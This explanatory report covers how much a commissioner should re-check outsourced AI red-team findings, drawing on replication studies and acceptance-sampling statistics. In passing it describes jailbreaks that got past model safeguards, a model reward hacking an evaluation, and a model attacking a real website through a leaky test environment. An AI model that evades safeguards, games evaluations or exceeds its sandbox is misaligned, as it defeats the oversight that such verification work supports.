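# How much re-verification of outsourced AI red-team findings is enough to trust them

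## What is handed over, and what does it mean to verify it?

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a hostile user or an accident exposes them. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in the 2023 US executive order on AI: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". To red-team an AI model, testers write prompts, hold long conversations or set up tasks meant to draw out harmful or unintended behaviour, and they record what the model does. Some testers write every prompt by hand, while others use a second model or a template to generate prompts in bulk.

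Outside teams do much of this work. The organisation that orders it, the commissioner, is often the model's developer, but it may also be a company that wants to build the model into a product. The outside team, the evaluator, hands over a list of findings. A finding is one reported result, normally a failure of the model, with the evidence for it. Based on the list, the commissioner may hold back a release, retrain the model or change a filter. It seldom has the resources to reproduce everything, so it checks some findings and takes the rest on trust. Re-verification is any check of a finding by the commissioner that does not rely on the evaluator's word. Most of the theory about how much to check comes from factories that accept deliveries of parts and from sponsors of clinical trials, who have long had to make the same decision about other people's work.

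OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Outsiders can discover new problems, as when testers of GPT-4o's speech feature found that the model would sometimes imitate the user's own voice. They also find ways around existing safeguards. DALL-E testers found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release. Some outsiders bring expertise, such as the scientists who assessed how well the o1 models could develop biological protocols. Ahmad and colleagues also value outsiders' independence because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

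Hiring red-teamers for their expertise makes re-verification harder, though. A commissioner that hires virologists because it employs none cannot simply ask its own staff whether the virologists judged an answer correctly. Ahmad and colleagues expect this difficulty to grow, because judging a more capable model's output takes more knowledge. They also describe external red-teaming as costly in time and money, and a commissioner that repeated all of it would spend much of that time and money again.

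### The anatomy of a finding

For someone else to check a finding, the evaluator has to hand over the exact model version; the settings, including any tools and safeguards; the full input; the full output, or the full transcript if the model acts in several steps; the number of attempts, including unsuccessful ones; the scoring rule the judge applied; and the claimed severity. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure.

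OpenAI's instructions to red-teamers cover part of this. Ahmad and colleagues list the common elements: the prompt and the model's response (or the whole conversation), the category of the finding, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how the tester chose that level. They don't list the number of attempts, but OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators disclose the budget in tokens and retries, along with the claim under test, the model and its reasoning setting, the tools, the safeguards, and how they checked that the result was valid.

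A transcript of a harmful answer should be read alongside the number of attempts, because the text looks the same whether the answer appeared on the first try or the thousandth. The model version matters as much, because developers often give evaluators an early snapshot without the final product's safeguards. A real failure in that snapshot may no longer occur by the time the product ships.

The "full input" needs careful definition for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), because the surrounding software, or harness, supplies tools, memory and retries. In an evaluation of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak, meaning an attack that gets past a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. Its testers built a custom harness that kept the attack pattern in place across turns and after blocks. A commissioner that received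 only the final prompt could not rerun that attack.

### Four ways to check

The table lists the checks by how much work they usually take, but the order can vary. For example, re-scoring a very long agent transcript may take more work than rerunning a one-line prompt.

| Check | What the commissioner does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the evidence and asks whether it supports the claim | The complete finding and a reviewer's time |
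| Re-scoring | Gives the saved output to a fresh judge who does not know the evaluator's verdict | The full output, the scoring rule and a competent judge |
| Rerunning | Executes the recorded input or scenario afresh and scores the new output | Everything above, plus the same model version, settings and harness |
| Rediscovery | Gives a tester only the description of the failure and asks for an example | A skilled tester, a budget and access to the model |

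Fabrication is the hardest fault to catch without much effort. A reader may notice a careless forgery if, for example, the output is in a format the model never uses, but a careful one reads well, and a fresh judge will score it as a failure just as the evaluator did. Rerunning the prompt is a better test, at least for frequent failures. If the evaluator reports that a prompt works nine times in ten and ten reruns produce nothing, the commissioner has good grounds for suspicion. If the reported rate is once in two hundred attempts, ten reruns without a failure are very little evidence of fabrication. A commissioner that hosts the model can also look for the original exchange in its server logs, unless the testing was done under zero-data retention, where the developer keeps no copy of inputs and outputs. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) lists zero-data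 retention among the forms of access OpenAI has given to outside assessors.

In a misjudgement, the output is genuine but the verdict on it is wrong. The natural remedy is to re-score the output, while rerunning the test may not help. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. Its first-pass results for GPT-5.4 corresponded to about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts (reward hacking), and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. Rerunning the tests under the original scoring would have given the inflated figure again.

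A fresh judge may also disagree with the original judgment even if no one made an error. Ahmad and colleagues say that a key challenge after a campaign is deciding whether an example breaks an existing policy, or whether any policy covers it. If the scoring rule was vague, two competent judges can disagree about the same text, and the commissioner learns more about the rule than about the finding.

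A model can answer the same input differently each time, so the commissioner needs reruns to estimate independently how often a failure occurs. Reading or re-scoring the findings gives only the rate that the evaluator's own attempt count suggests. OpenAI points out that even a low success rate can matter when an attacker can keep trying.

Misconfiguration covers findings that come from the test set-up and would not arise under the conditions the evaluator describes. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident, reported to it by the security firm Irregular in July 2026, in which a test environment meant to be sealed off gave models access to the public internet, and one model attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Rerunning a test in the same faulty environment repeats the fault, but a rerun on the commissioner's own systems is much more likely to expose it, provided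 the commissioner builds the set-up from the written description and does not copy the evaluator's files.

Rediscovery goes furthest in that direction, since the second tester starts with almost nothing from the first. If the second tester still finds the weakness, that is strong evidence that it is real and not limited to one string of text. Not finding it is only weak evidence against the original finding, because the second tester may have less skill or a smaller budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a cyber evaluation from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59 percent and was still rising. A tester with a tenth of the original evaluator's budget could easily miss a real weakness.

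### True and reproduced are different things

Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot disclosed a customer's address in 3 of 20 attempts with a certain prompt, and that the true per-run rate (the probability that the failure appears in a single run under the stated conditions) is 15 percent. If the commissioner reruns the prompt once, there is an 85 percent chance of seeing no disclosure. Even after five independent reruns, there is still about a 44 percent chance (0.85^5) that the commissioner will have failed to reproduce a true finding.

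In a second finding, the evaluator reports that the model gives working instructions for defeating an alarm. The model produces much the same text in all five reruns, and a keyword rule marks each one as a failure. An alarm engineer reads the text and sees that the instructions would do nothing. The finding is false, even though it reproduced in every rerun. Both cases are illustrations with invented figures.

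A finding is therefore invalid if its claim is false as stated, whatever the reruns show. If the evaluator had written that the chatbot "reliably" discloses the address, the same 15 percent rate would make the finding invalid. A precise claim with an attempt count is easier to defend and to check.

The commissioner usually has to decide whether to accept or reject the report as a whole. The tolerable invalid rate is the share of invalid findings above which it wants to reject the report. If that rate is 10 percent and the report holds 60 findings, the commissioner can tolerate up to six invalid ones. Relying on the report when 15 are invalid would be a false acceptance. Rejecting it when only two are invalid, because both happened to land in the small sample checked, would be a false rejection. The commissioner will make more false rejections than it realises if it counts every unsuccessful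 rerun as an invalid finding, and more false acceptances if it counts every successful rerun as proof that a finding is valid.

### What developers do now

In November 2025, OpenAI described three forms of outside assessment. Outside laboratories run independent evaluations with their own methods, often on early versions of a model. Other assessors review OpenAI's methods for assessing risk. Subject-matter experts try the model on tasks from their own field and answer structured surveys. OpenAI distinguishes these assessments from red-teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It does not describe how its staff check accuracy or say what share of results, if any, they rerun, so the review could be anything from a careful reading to a full replication.

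The commitment to verify is firmer for reports of ordinary software flaws. Under OpenAI's policy on software vulnerabilities, the security team re-verifies each report it receives by investigating to validate the flaw, and then determines the flaw's impact and severity. This takes less work than re-verifying a model's failures would, because a software flaw often behaves the same way on every attempt.

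The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, gives the fullest description of replication, but it covers outsiders checking tests a developer has already run, rather than a developer checking outsiders' findings. In this process, which the Forum calls confirmatory assessment, outsiders may rerun the tests, review the methods without running anything, or trace the reasoning from results to safety conclusions. The Forum reports that assessors who rerun tests seldom repeat the whole suite. They more commonly pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold.

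A commissioner could use that selection rule for an evaluator's report, since it doesn't depend on who checks whom. But checking results chosen because they look important or odd reveals little about the rest of the list, which the commissioner means to take on trust.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that replication is often difficult because it may require a nearly identical model version and full documentation, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics. Assessors who manage it often find implementation errors, biased scoring, or results that shift with a small change in the prompt or the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. A review of methods alone cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests are run.

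A review can still be the sensible choice when repeating the work would be too expensive. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could repeat such work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI then recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others.

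### The embedded assessments of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two developers began bringing evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require redactions.

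The first assessment showed how much that right can matter. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that its staff could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic can re-examine that evidence, but an outside reader has only METR's account of it and, for the redacted part, cannot do even the easiest check.

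On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols have headings for scoping, security, disputes, employee discussions, conflicts of interest and publication, but none for replication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. One of Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), resembles a verification rule. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule applies to the evaluator, and OpenAI takes on no matching duty to check Apollo's findings.

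Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts six weeks and covers a handful of models, at least one of which is available only inside OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models. The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee will have evidence that the public lacks. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than what OpenAI had promised.

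In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants developers to have time to fix findings before evaluators publish them. This is reasonable for safety, but a repaired model no longer shows the failure. By about the time a finding is published, no one can rerun it unless the developer has kept the tested version available.

It is hard to tell from the public record whether developers re-verify what outsiders tell them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* counted 1,120 distinct findings in 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The company may have tested the finding and disbelieved it, fixed the problem without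 announcing it, or ignored it, and the count does not distinguish between these cases.

### Does any standard name a fraction?

None of the company policies or industry documents described above specifies what fraction of findings a commissioner should reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum presented its 2025 account as a description of current practice and noted that no prescribed standards existed at the time. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* treats the disclosures in the playbook as practices fit for standardisation, but standardising them would settle only what the evaluator hands over, not what the commissioner does with it. Developers' own safety frameworks are unlikely to provide a figure, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them and found vague commitments and little independent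 oversight. All this evidence comes from developers and the groups around them. It does not rule out a figure in the formal texts of NIST or ISO, in the EU's code of practice, or in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on operating conditions, and a commissioner bound by one of those should check it first.

The nearest thing to a working number for how much to re-check comes from software maintenance. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes inspect_evals, a repository of more than 70 AI evaluations, many of which volunteers have rebuilt from published papers. To check a rebuilt version, contributors run leading models on it and compare the scores with the reference results, which should agree within 5 percent. The maintainers ask for a run on the whole dataset where feasible, but because of cost, contributors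 often use a random subset, either 10 to 20 percent of the data or as much as $100 will cover.

Deviations beyond 5 percent are fairly common, and the maintainers treat them as a reason to investigate. Often the mismatch arose because the original authors had not published the temperature or the exact model endpoint. For agentic evaluations, which have few and varied tasks, comparing scores may be useless because the agent completes no tasks. Contributors then read the logs by hand to rule out an obvious, fixable fault.

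Abbas and colleagues call the cost caps arbitrary and do not defend the percentage as a principle. They concede that small subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases, and they suggest sampling by difficulty or task type as an improvement.

Another reason not to borrow the figure is that a tenth of a large dataset can estimate a benchmark score tolerably well because the score is an average over many items, but a red-team report is a list of separate claims, any one of which may be the reason for holding back a release. These lists can also be short. By the Belfer Center's totals, published reports average about two and a half findings, so a 20 percent sample of a typical report would be half a finding.

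## How often do reported AI failures fail to hold up?

How many findings a commissioner should check depends partly on how many it expects to be invalid. If 2 percent of the findings in a 60-finding report are invalid, the report contains about one false claim, and a random sample of ten will probably miss it. If 20 percent are invalid, the report contains twelve false claims, and a sample of ten will include two on average. These rates are only illustrative, but any sampling plan has to start with a guess at the invalid rate.

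The closest measurements come from researchers who re-checked other technical claims, such as demonstrations of software flaws, coding agents' results and AI-written code reviews. The share that failed ranged from about 1 percent to 67 percent, in large part because the researchers counted different things as failures.

### Reports that nobody can rerun

A proof of concept is a short demonstration, usually code or a list of steps, that someone can trigger a particular software flaw. It serves the same purpose as the evidence in a red-team finding. For *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited security researchers to reproduce a random sample of 150 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that had proofs of concept. Two groups each attempted all 150. Where their results differed, they discussed the case and tried again until they agreed.

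The participants reproduced 42 of the 150 reports (28 percent) using only the information in them. They reproduced another 76 by drawing on their own expertise, other reports of the same flaw, and language models that suggested missing details. They could not reproduce the remaining 32 (21 percent). For 22 of these, they could not rebuild the environment, for instance because the software was closed-source or the vulnerable version was no longer available. Another eight lacked necessary information, usually the steps that trigger the flaw. Nobody could determine why the last two failed.

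All 32 had an entry in the public catalogue, so most are probably real flaws that a competent outsider can no longer demonstrate. Dang and colleagues did not show that any of them was false.

Participants ultimately failed to reproduce only 4 of the 83 vulnerabilities that could be triggered by running code, but failed on 28 of the 67 that required manual steps. The manual ones also took longer, an average of 5.5 hours compared with 3, excluding the time to set up the environment. A red-team finding delivered as a script is probably also easier and faster to reproduce than one that describes a long conversation in prose, although the study didn't test this.

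Many of these omissions are also preventable. In a wider set of about 456,000 reports, an automated tool found the triggering steps in only 58 percent, and a description of what a reader would see if the flaw had been triggered in under 1 percent. Reports were more complete on sites with a fixed submission form. Those on Red Hat's bug tracker, which uses one, contained an average of 80 percent of the expected components, compared with 23 percent on Openwall, which accepts any format. A commissioner can require such a form in the contract.

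Recent research code can also fail to run, so old software explains only part of the problem. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) examined 104 papers in which language models or agents exploit, validate or repair software flaws. Outsiders could still access the code for 59 of them. Chen sampled 18 of those, 11 from 2025 or 2026, and ran the code as supplied. Ten completed their declared workflow, and one more did so after Chen installed missing software. The other seven failed both times. Some did not list the software they depended on, and others needed outside services or datasets.

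### Same input, different result

An agent's transcript records the commands the agent issued and what the computer returned. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed the recorded commands of 94 coding-agent runs in fresh copies of the original environment and compared every output with the record. Before comparing, they masked values that always change, such as timestamps and temporary file paths. The model took no part in the replay, so its randomness could not cause a mismatch.

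Seventy of the 94 records matched (74 percent), and the share for a second agent was 72 percent. In 22 of the 24 mismatches, the printed output differed from the record, typically because a command had printed a random token or listed items in an unstable order. Of the 70 matches, 42 counted only because the comparison ignored the order of lines or characters. These results don't suggest that the agents' recorded failures were false. A commissioner that required matching output would reject about a quarter of these records even if it ignored order, and more if it didn't.

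Comparing final verdicts is a less strict test. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) re-ran 312 patches that AI agents had written and that had passed the official tests of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. They ran each patch three times under conditions meant to imitate the official ones. Eleven did not repeat their accepted result. Another 20 could not be compared because the control runs for their tasks failed or never finished. The replay had no network connection and used local copies of the packages each project needs, so missing files may account for some of the 11.

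These patches were successes, but most red-team findings are failures, so the study's control group is more useful here. It contained 112 patches that the official evaluation had rejected, and nine of them (8 percent) passed every rerun. In a follow-up on other tasks, 3 of 63 did the same. Ding and colleagues did not establish why. These are small numbers from one benchmark, but they are more relevant to a commissioner than most, because in each case a recorded AI failure did not recur.

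The same researchers also re-executed 1,929 archived verdicts on a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In all six reruns, 23 verdicts (1.2 percent) differed from the record. Seven of these followed a later revision of the list of required tests, and nine needed a web page that the isolated replay could not reach. The other seven differences had no known cause and did not recur when the researchers repeated the exercise on another computer.

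The replay behind the 1.2 percent figure tested a saved patch and never asked the model to write a new one, so the figure doesn't measure how much the model's behaviour varies. Chance affects the results much more when the model runs again. Shen and colleagues gave one agent the same 150 tasks eight times each, and on 45 of them it succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

Success rates averaged over many prompts are steadier. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks from the papers that described them. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the reported rates, with a mean absolute gap of 5.7 points. These figures were calculated after a second attempt at attacks that had first fallen more than ten points short.

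### Claims that run and are still false

A demonstration can run without error and still not show the vulnerability it claims to show. Chen also tested a benchmark of 102 cases produced by a language-model system, each meant to reproduce a named vulnerability. If a case depends on that vulnerability, it should stop raising an alarm once the software is repaired. Chen took 30 of the cases that had raised an alarm and ran them on a repaired version, and 20 of them still raised it.

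One script, meant to demonstrate a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, crashed the vulnerable version by passing an empty value directly to an internal function. Doing this also crashes the repaired version, and a comment in the script read "simulate vulnerability". In 58 of the 102 cases, the vulnerability named in the script differed from the one on its folder. Chen also gave 19 demonstrations harmless input, and seven still reported a vulnerability. Only two cases passed every test.

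Anyone using the figure of 20 in 30 elsewhere should discount it heavily. All the cases came from one benchmark, and Chen warns against treating the result as a population estimate. Some of the supposedly repaired versions also drew on discontinued software sources that never contained the fix, so an alarm after those "repairs" is not evidence against the demonstration.

A similar test gave nearly the opposite result. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents attack 13 Android applications and scored each attempt with hidden checks on the application's state, such as whether a protected record had changed. When the researchers replayed the 124 successful runs against a repaired version, the effect disappeared in 120. They did not show that the other four were false. The contrast suggests that whether reported failures hold up depends heavily on how the evaluator first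 confirmed success. Many of the demonstrations in Chen's benchmark only printed a message saying that the attack had worked.

Findings that are written arguments have to be checked by reading. In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review five files that control what AI agents are allowed to do. Kwon pooled the findings, removed duplicates and stripped out the original severity grades. Five other Claude instances then compared the claims with the source files and judged 8 of about 75 (11 percent) to be factually wrong. With so few findings, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 20 percent from sampling error alone.

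The number of rejected findings also depended on which model graded them. On a slightly shorter list of 69 findings, a Gemini model rejected 7 and GPT-5.5 rejected 14. All three figures come from AI models, and no person checked the full list.

The severity grades held up much worse than the findings themselves. The original reviews had given their top grade to seven distinct findings, and none of the three model families gave that grade to any of them. Most were real but less serious. Before checking starts, a commissioner therefore has to decide whether a real finding with an inflated severity counts as invalid. It probably should if the severity would be the reason for holding back a release.

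A recorded failure may also result from a faulty test. Ding and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate from July 2026 that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, some because they reject working solutions.

### What acceptance rates measure

The share of reports that recipients accept gives another estimate of validity. While building and running their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities and notified the applications' maintainers. By publication, the maintainers had validated 12, patching seven and acknowledging five.

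That puts acceptance at 52 percent. The other 48 percent were not necessarily false, since a report may be unvalidated because the maintainer rejected it or because nobody has opened it yet. Zhang and colleagues note that AI agents now report vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can review them. In their example, one release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities credited to a single AI model, whereas its developer, Mozilla, had shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025. At that rate, a backlog can lower acceptance even if the reports are as good as before.

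Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report, may also reject a report because someone else sent it first, because the affected product is out of scope or because the company considers the behaviour acceptable. Only reports rejected as false count towards the invalid rate. None of these studies measured acceptance at an AI flaw bounty or a public red-teaming event, so neither can yet provide a starting estimate. A commissioner that runs its own bounty may already have better evidence in its rejection records, if its staff recorded the reasons.

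### How much of this is falsehood?

The table separates results that a checker could not confirm from those that someone gave good grounds to call false.

| Study and material | Not confirmed | Shown to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, demonstrations of software flaws | 32 of 150 (21%) | None; two unexplained |
| Chen, code from research papers | 7 of 18 (39%) | None; the code did not run |
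| Chen, AI-produced demonstrations | 20 of 30 (67%) | Many, but some repaired versions lacked the fix |
| Ding and colleagues, accepted patches | 11 of 312 (4%), and 20 not testable | None; missing files possible |
| Ding and colleagues, rejected patches | 9 of 112 (8%) | Unknown |
| Ding and colleagues, archived verdicts | 23 of 1,929 (1%) | Unknown; test revisions and network access explain 16 |
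| Shen and colleagues, agent transcripts | 24 of 94 (26%) | None; mostly unstable printed values |
| Kwon, AI-written review findings | 8 of about 75 (11%) | All eight, according to AI graders |
| Zhang and colleagues, reports to maintainers | 11 of 23 (48%) | Unknown |

Checkers who had to rebuild something often failed, and they seldom learned whether the original claim was true. They found false claims mainly by testing the claim itself, either by repairing the software or by comparing a written statement with the source code. A better submission form and a preserved copy of the test environment would prevent most failures to rebuild, and repeated runs would help account for chance. None of these measures would have exposed the problem with the OpenSSL script, which came with its code and ran reliably.

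Confusing these causes can lead a commissioner to reject an accurate report. Suppose all 60 findings in a report are true, and the commissioner tolerates up to six invalid ones. If its share of failed reproductions matches Dang and colleagues', about 13 findings will look invalid, and it will reject the report.

### Why a paid red team may do better or worse

Red-team findings should in some ways be easier to reproduce than the vulnerabilities in Dang and colleagues' sample. Those vulnerabilities dated as far back as 2003, whereas a red-team report is usually only weeks old when the commissioner reads it. A commissioner that developed the model can also keep the tested version, so fewer findings should become impossible to reproduce because the test environment no longer exists. A company that only rents access to a model cannot rely on this, because the provider may replace the version at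 any time.

Other differences suggest that red-team findings would fail to hold up more often than the claims in these studies. Catalogued vulnerabilities and officially accepted patches have already passed somebody's check, while the commissioner may be the first outsider to examine a red-team finding, so false claims should be more common in a fresh report. Most of the studies also reran saved code, whereas confirming a red-team finding usually requires the model to produce the failure again, which adds chance variation.

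The people and their incentives also differ. Professional red-teamers have a reputation to protect and can review their findings before delivery, which the AI reviewer in Kwon's experiment did not do in the same way. But if the contract pays per finding, they have a reason to include doubtful ones. These studies don't show which effect is larger.

The samples are also less informative than their size implies. All of Chen's demonstrations came from one system, and all of Kwon's findings came from one model reading five files, so a single recurring flaw in the system or the model could produce many of the errors. Another evaluator with different flaws could have a very different error rate.

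### A range to start from

A commissioner that knows nothing about its evaluator can reasonably start by assuming that 10 percent of findings are invalid. This is close to two known rates: 8 percent of rejected patches later passed, and Claude graders called 11 percent of review findings wrong. Because the guess is a judgement drawn from neighbouring fields, the commissioner should check whether its plan still works at 2 percent and at 20 percent.

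The low figure suits findings with saved outputs, mechanical scoring and control tests that the evaluator ran before delivery. For caution, it is slightly higher than the 1.2 percent disagreement rate in the archive of coding verdicts. The high figure suits findings that depend on one reviewer's judgment, and it matches the share that GPT-5.5, the strictest grader, rejected in Kwon's experiment.

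Findings that a model generated in bulk, supported only by an automatic success message, may fall well outside this range. Chen's result makes a rate above one half conceivable for such findings but cannot establish it. It is less work to return the list and ask the evaluator to show that each test produces no success message on harmless input. Sampling can wait until then.

The commissioner needs a separate allowance for findings it cannot reproduce for other reasons. An allowance of 5 to 25 percent is plausible if the evaluator hands over complete files. Without those files, far more findings may fail on the first attempt, since attempts to reproduce from reports alone succeeded 28 percent of the time.

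The result should show these unresolved cases. For cases without a completed test, Chen reported best and worst bounds instead of guessing the missing answers. A commissioner can do the same. For example, if it checks 20 findings, proves one false and cannot run three, the invalid share of that sample is between 5 and 20 percent. The three unresolved findings then matter more to the decision than the false one, and asking the evaluator for the missing files may settle them.

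## How many findings must be checked to trust a report?

A commissioner with a guess at the invalid rate still has to choose how many findings to check. Engineers in the American telephone industry faced the same choice in the 1920s, when factories made huge numbers of parts and inspecting every one was expensive. In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) used probability theory to protect the buyer from bad deliveries with as little inspection as possible. Their approach, acceptance sampling, uses a random sample of items to decide whether to accept the whole batch. The US military applied it to bullets during the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook by NIST, the US standards agency.

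The arithmetic is simplest if every check gives a certain answer, all findings matter equally, and no two share a cause. Dodge and Romig likewise assumed that an inspector never overlooks a defect. These assumptions fit AI failures poorly, and dropping them usually raises the number of checks needed, so the figures below are best read as minimums.

### The parts of a sampling plan

A basic plan specifies the batch size (N), the number of items to check (n), and the acceptance number (c), which is the most bad items the sample can contain for the batch to pass. For a commissioner, the batch is the evaluator's list of findings and a bad item is an invalid finding. Under the plan "200, 51, 0", the commissioner checks 51 of 200 findings and rejects the report if any of those 51 is invalid.

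The sample has to be random. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, describe mixing numbered chips in a bowl and drawing as many as the plan requires. A commissioner can number the findings and select the sample with a random number generator. If the commissioner instead picks findings that look surprising, the calculations below don't apply.

A commissioner who checks only some of the findings risks false acceptance and false rejection. The probability of accepting a batch whose quality is at a stated bad level is called the consumer's risk, and the probability of rejecting a batch at a stated good level is called the producer's risk. Dodge and Romig set the consumer's risk at 10 percent because they had found that value most useful in practice. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 10 percent for the consumer's risk and 5 percent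 for the producer's risk as the standard values, while NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives a typical range of 1 to 20 percent for each. These values are conventions, and a commissioner can choose others.

Designers usually calculate the consumer's risk for a batch exactly at the tolerable limit. Any worse batch has a smaller chance of passing. The examples below use a tolerable invalid rate of 5 percent and a consumer's risk of 5 percent, so the commissioner has a 95 percent chance of rejecting a report that is exactly at the limit.

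### The chance of drawing no invalid finding

Suppose a report has ten findings, two of them invalid, and the commissioner checks three at random. The first is valid with probability 8/10. If it is, seven of the remaining nine are valid, so the second is valid with probability 7/9. If that one is also valid, the third is valid with probability 6/8. Multiplying the three gives about 0.47, so almost half the time the commissioner would see only valid findings.

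The same reasoning works for any report. If D of the N findings are invalid and the commissioner checks n of them, then

P(no invalid finding drawn) = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

The denominators shrink because the commissioner doesn't check the same finding twice. This is sampling without replacement, so the probabilities are hypergeometric. To find the sample size, the commissioner sets D at the tolerable limit and raises n until the product falls to 5 percent or less.

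In a report of 20 findings, a 5 percent invalid rate means one invalid finding. If a commissioner checks n findings chosen at random, the chance of missing the invalid one is (20 − n)/20. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the commissioner has to check 19 findings, or 95 percent of the list.

At the same rate, a report of 200 findings contains ten invalid ones. Checking 50 findings leaves a 5.2 percent chance of missing all ten, and checking 51 lowers it to 4.9 percent. A report of 2,000 findings contains 100 invalid ones, and 58 checks are enough to bring the chance of missing them all below 5 percent.

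| Findings in the report | Invalid at 5 percent | Checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it | Share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| 200 | 10 | 51 | 26% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 58 | 3% |

The report grows tenfold between the last two rows, but the sample grows by only seven findings. In a very long report, removing a few findings hardly changes the mix of those that remain, so each draw is valid with probability close to 0.95, and the chance of n valid draws in a row is close to 0.95^n. That chance falls below 5 percent at n = 59, so a report of any length needs at most 59 checks for this level of protection.

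*Acceptance Sampling*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, makes the same comparison with a fixed sample of 20 items, where an inspector accepts a batch only if none of the sampled items is defective. If 5 percent of all the items are defective, the inspector accepts a batch of 1,000 with probability 0.355 and an infinitely large batch with probability 0.358.

Sampling doesn't reduce the work of checking a report with only two or three findings, which is about the average for published AI evaluations. A commissioner should check every finding in such a report, or accept that it is relying on the evaluator's word for the rest.

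### Ten percent, and the square root of N plus one

People without a formula for sample size often check a fixed percentage. According to *Acceptance Sampling*, manufacturers commonly specified samples of 5, 10 or 20 percent before modern sampling plans became widespread, in the mistaken belief that a constant percentage gives constant protection. In its example, an inspector checks 10 percent of each batch and rejects the batch if any sampled item is defective. When 4 percent of the items in a batch are defective, the inspector accepts 81 percent of batches of 50 items, 65 percent of batches of 100, 42 percent of batches of 200, and 1.35 percent of batches of 1,000.

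A producer of mediocre goods would therefore want to deliver them in lots of 50. An evaluator could similarly split one long report into several short ones.

The other popular rule is to check the square root of the batch size, plus one. Torbek (2009), in *Square Root of (N) + 1 Sampling Plan*, traces it to agricultural inspectors in the 1920s and an unpublished report of 1927. The US Food and Drug Administration came to use it, as did nearly every pharmaceutical company, usually for incoming raw materials. The table shows how both rules perform when 5 percent of findings are invalid and the commissioner rejects the report if any checked finding is invalid. It rounds the square-root rule's result up to a whole number.

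| Rule | 20 findings | 200 findings | 2,000 findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent: checks | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 10 percent: chance of catching the report | 10% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| Square root plus one: checks | 6 | 16 | 46 |
| Square root plus one: chance of catching the report | 30% | 57% | 91% |

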